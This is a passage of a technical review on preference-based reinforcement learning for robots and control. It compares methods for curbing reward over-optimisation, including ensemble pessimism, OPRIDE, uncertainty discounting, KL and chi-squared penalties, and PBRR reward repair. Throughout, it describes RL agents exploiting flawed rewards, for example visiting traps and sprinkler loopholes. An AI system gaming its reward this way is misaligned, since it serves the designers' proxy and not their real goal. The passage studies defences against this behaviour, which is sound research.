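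Hahami's group treats the reward of each behaviour as a probability distribution instead of a single number. An imagined adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays a price of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can reach, with the price included, becomes the reward for training. For an ensemble with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ this is

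$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the distribution becomes prohibitive and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, while as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\tilde r = \mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the mean-minus-spread rule with the weight on the variance set by $\beta$.

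In the table's example, kicking gets a reward of 0.50 when $\beta$ is 1, just below 0.55 for the steady run, and 0.11 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The bell-curve version gives kicking 0.47 and −0.75 for the same values of $\beta$. The −0.75 is lower than all three scores, so it can't be their average under any distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this version for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score.

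Both versions need a good estimate of the spread. The typical error in an estimated variance is 71% of its value with five models and 100% with three, the ensemble size in PEBBLE. The penalty also depends on the reward's scale. If the learned rewards collapse to a tenth of their range, the variance falls to a hundredth of its previous value, and the penalty almost disappears at the same $\beta$.

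This account is theoretical and has no experiments. The closest test of a pessimistic reward ensemble in control is the planning study. There, subtracting one standard deviation from the predicted reward helped on the drawer task with scripted labels but not on the plate task.

### Discounting the future where value estimates disagree

OPRIDE lowers the discount factor instead of the reward. It learns offline from a fixed dataset, with only ten comparisons of 50-step segments per task. It trains two reward models and a critic on each, then lowers the discount from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of samples in each training batch on which the critics disagree most.

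If a step has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 50, the critic's training target is 50 at a discount of 0.99 and 35.5 at 0.7. Lowering the discount therefore reduces the effect of an overestimated future value on earlier steps, although each step's own reward still counts in full. The change is pessimistic only when values are positive. If the next state had a value of −50, the lower discount would raise the target from −49 to −34.5 and make an uncertain action look better. *OPRIDE* assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules this out, but comparisons alone don't determine the sign of a learned reward.

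OPRIDE also selects comparisons differently, choosing the two trajectories whose *difference* in value the two critics disagree about most. This avoids using labels on behaviour that a good policy would never show.

The experiments used Meta-World datasets of 1,000 trajectories, 950 of them mostly random. The baseline in the next table is Preference Transformer, the reward model that OPRIDE builds on. The second column adds a penalty on uncertain rewards, and the last two use the variable discount. Scores are normalised true returns, averaged over five runs.

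| Task | Baseline, random questions | Reward penalty, random questions | Variable discount, random questions | Variable discount, chosen questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bin picking | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 | 93.3 |
| Button press over a wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 79.0 |
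| Reaching | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 78.5 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 | 83.5 |

The variable discount alone adds 12 points on average, and the choice of questions adds another 25. Penalising the reward directly adds less than one point. With the variable discount in place, choosing questions where the *reward* models disagree gave an average of 56.8, no better than choosing them at random.

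Too much pessimism hurt performance. On bin picking, lowering the reduced discount from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the score from 93.3 to 72.1, and applying it to 50% of the data instead of 30% cut the score to 73.2. Neither change made a difference on the button task. The chosen settings gave the best result on all four tasks tested, but those tasks are also in the main comparison, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller. Without access to the true return, a user would also have no direct way to choose the settings.

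The full method sometimes scored lower than the baseline where the baseline's reward already worked well. It scored 61.4 against the baseline's 80.7 on a basketball task, 45.4 against 51.3 on soccer and 38.7 against 48.2 on one kitchen dataset. On most locomotion datasets, the two were within a few points of each other. The methods differ in both the discount and the questions, so the lower scores may not come from pessimism.

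A reward learned from ten labels can be worse than a reward of zero at every step, which beat the baseline on six of seven tasks and scored 29.0 against 8.0 on sweeping. The variable discount with random questions scored 28.7 on sweeping, so its gain there may come from weakening a harmful reward rather than from using a good one. The full method beat the zero reward on all seven tasks, but only by 59.1 to 57.5 on pushing an object. The experiments don't report returns under the learned reward, so they can't show directly whether over-optimisation fell.

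### Dividing value by uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by dividing its estimated value by a measure of doubt:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five critics' estimates, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that different annotators give. The designer can weight the two deviations differently, but in the experiments both had a weight of 1. With those weights, a value of 10 with both deviations at 1 counts as 3.3. A value of −10 would count as −3.3, so this rule has the same problem with negative values as OPRIDE's discount.

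In the experiments, three simulated annotators give a numerical reward to each state and action instead of comparing pairs. One annotator's rewards are five times as noisy in the harmful states as elsewhere, so disagreement between the annotators partly reveals which states are harmful. Disagreement between real annotators might not.

In a 6-by-6 grid world, the agent can collect an observed reward of 4 at a trap that lowers its true return, or 10 at the real goal. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning visited the trap 16.2 times per episode and had a true return of −19.8. With discounting, the agent almost never visited the trap, and its true return was −4.0.

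On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274 (another table for the same grid gives 141 and 10). But this caution seems to have made the agent miss the goal. The 274 visits alone add about 11 points per episode, and 80 steps at −0.1 each subtract at most 8. The average observed reward was only 1.2, so the agent can't have regularly earned the 10 points for reaching the goal.

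The robot results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Singha trained a separate walker with a penalty on sudden joint movements and used its return, about 110, as the reference for proper walking. Discounting kept the walker near 110, while standard algorithms reached about 350, which Singha treats as exploitation. But the benchmark walker earns 1 per step for staying upright, so a return of 110 could also come from a walker that falls after a hundred steps. Walkers trained on the true reward reached 1,927 in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The method may therefore have prevented ordinary progress as well as exploitation. It also took two to three times as much computation as training a single critic.

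### A drone trained to seek uncertainty

An ensemble can also push the policy *towards* behaviour that its members disagree about. Merk, Geles and colleagues, in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, did this while teaching a drone to fly continuous powerloops, a looping acrobatic manoeuvre. Each of their reward networks predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every step. Adding these up over a clip gives a total mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance of preferring clip A is

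$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which replaces the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged. A second loss term therefore pulls the average standard deviation towards a fixed target, which also sets the scale of the rewards.

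During policy training, the drone receives the ensemble's average reward plus a random, non-negative bonus that averages 0.8 times the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores. In the earlier example, the bonus raises the reward for kicking from 0.60 to 0.94 and the reward for the steady run only from 0.55 to 0.58. As with UBP2's optimistic planner, the bonus helps correct the mistake only while new labels keep arriving. Before each retraining, the program resets the network that did worst on the newest labels.

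With 1,000 scripted labels, the drone reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary preference method. On a simulated walker with the same number of labels, the scores were:

| Method | Highest average true return |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on the true reward | 931 |
| Ordinary preference method | 719 |
| With predicted standard deviations | 778 |
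| With the bonus as well | 829 |
| With resets as well | 815 |

Each additional change made a difference no larger than the variation between the three runs, so the results don't show which changes matter. The scores are the best each method reached during training, so they would not show a later fall in true return caused by over-optimisation. No run tested whether the bonus wastes effort when the reward is already accurate.

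The drone also learned the manoeuvre from 1,000 human labels, and the policy worked on a real drone without further training. People agreed with the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs, so a high score under that reward is a weak measure of whether people like the flying. The study is good evidence that 1,000 human labels can be enough to learn a difficult physical skill, but it isn't good evidence that ensembles prevent exploitation.

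### Staying near known behaviour

A penalty on leaving known behaviour doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it can limit the damage even from an error they all share. It needs a *reference policy* $\pi_0$ whose behaviour is acceptable. Training then maximises the learned return minus a penalty:

$$\hat J(\pi) - \beta\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,s_t)\big)\Big]$$

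Multiplying the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$ turns it into an average per step. STAR's conservative critic has a related effect because it steers the policy towards actions the robot has already tried.

In control, small changes per step can add up. Suppose the reference policy takes an action that topples the robot once in 10,000 steps, and the new policy takes it once in 100. The KL divergence is only 0.036 per step, the same as shifting one joint's average command by about a quarter of its standard deviation. But over 100 steps, the chance of falling rises from 1% to 63%. Some methods therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state, instead of their actions within each state.

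A small KL divergence over whole episodes can also allow a large loss if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the reference policy performs a certain stunt in one episode in a million. The stunt breaks the robot, for a true return of −100,000, but the learned reward gives it +100,000. A policy that performs the stunt in 1% of episodes has a KL divergence of only

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08$$

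Yet its average learned return rises by 1,000, and its average true return falls by 1,000.

How well a KL penalty limits exploitation of reward errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. Making behaviour with an error of size $M$ happen in a share $q$ of episodes raises the learned return by about $qM$. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, this adds roughly $qM^2/2$ to the KL divergence. That grows faster than the gain in return, so the penalty outweighs the gain for very large errors. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, with the chance of an error above $M$ falling only as $1/M^3$, the added divergence is roughly $3q\log M$. The gain then grows faster than the divergence, and no value of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is high enough to stop the optimiser from exploiting the largest errors.

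A χ² penalty uses the distance measure behind Bakshi and Bose's planning rule, which depends on the squared ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

For the stunt, the χ² divergence is about $0.01^2/0.000001 = 100$, whereas the KL divergence is 0.08. With the same heavy-tailed errors, the χ² penalty is about $\beta q^2M^3$. The optimiser can then gain at most $1/(4\beta M)$ from an error of size $M$, which is the maximum of $qM - \beta q^2M^3$ over $q$. This maximum shrinks as $M$ grows, so the largest errors offer the least gain.

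The χ² penalty is the same for a rare improvement as for an equally rare disaster. If the reference policy runs at top speed in one episode in a million, doing so in 1% of episodes also incurs a penalty of 100. Both penalties therefore suit a robot that already performs its task fairly well, but are poorly suited to one that starts with random movements, because almost everything useful is rare at first. The case for χ² over KL is also weaker for most reward models in control studies, because their tanh output limits the learned return of a 1,000-step episode to between −1,000 and 1,000. Errors can still be large, but they are bounded.

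*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* combined flawed hand-written rewards with penalties on how often the policy visits each state, or each state and action. KL penalties did better than square-root χ² penalties in a traffic task and an insulin task, so the theoretical advantage of χ² did not appear in these tasks. Although the researchers used the true reward to pick the best type and strength of penalty, the penalised policies still did worse than a method that corrected the reward itself.

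### Correcting a hand-written reward

That method is Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). An engineer can often write a reward that is mostly right but has a loophole. PBRR keeps this reward, $r_0$, and learns only a correction $g$, so the controller receives $r_0 + g$. The correction starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on $r_0 + g$.
2. Run this policy and a fixed reference policy, and ask which is better for every pair of episodes with one from each.
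3. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

The loss adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(r_0+g) + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{pairs } r_0 \text{ orders correctly}}{\text{average}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{other pairs}}{\text{average}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over episode $\tau$. The first penalty keeps the reward unchanged where it already matches the labels. When the reward orders a pair wrongly, the second penalises raising the better episode's reward more than lowering the worse episode's. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ordered pairs grows.

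The direction of the correction affects which behaviours the policy tries. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to kicking, 8 to galloping, which the policy hasn't tried, and 6 to the reference policy's walk, and suppose galloping is actually best. The policy kicks, and the labeller prefers the walk. If the program lowers kicking below 6, galloping now has the highest reward and the policy tries it next. If the program instead raises walking above 10, the policy copies the reference and never finds the gallop.

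Each of the four test tasks has a known loophole, and none involves robot locomotion or manipulation. A scripted teacher with Bradley–Terry noise supplied the labels.

| Task | What the hand-written reward gets wrong | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Values low treatment costs over health | 1,521 |
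| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so controlled cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Pays for a sprinkler that only makes them look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR had a clearly higher true return in three of the tasks than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the ordinary loss. In the traffic task, it only matched learning from scratch. Some alternatives caught up with enough labels, but their returns often rose and fell between rounds. The study plots scaled returns against the number of labels and gives no overall figure for the labels saved. The large label counts somewhat overstate the human effort, since 361 comparisons come from only 19 episodes of each policy.

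PBRR depends much more on the hand-written reward than on the reference policy. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the normal one, but PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when a random network replaced the hand-written reward. PBRR could still repair rewards that were too low for some good behaviour, although this took more labels in the tomato task.

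PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose a sprint is even better than the gallop, but the hand-written reward gives the sprint only 5. Once the policy gallops, it beats the reference in every comparison, and the reward already ranks those pairs as the labels do. PBRR therefore doesn't raise the reward for sprinting, and the policy keeps galloping.

Cao and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary loss to learn a correction to hand-written rewards, and did well on robot manipulation tasks. The same approach failed in the PBRR paper's tomato task, because the policy went straight to the sprinkler and the labels covered only that part of the grid. The PBRR paper suggests that Cao's hand-written rewards may already have led the robot to make real progress. If so, a simple correction may be enough when the first policy is roughly right, and comparisons with a reference policy matter more when it is not.

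The researchers also trained new policies on the finished rewards for more steps than the repair used. True return stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task, so they recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair.
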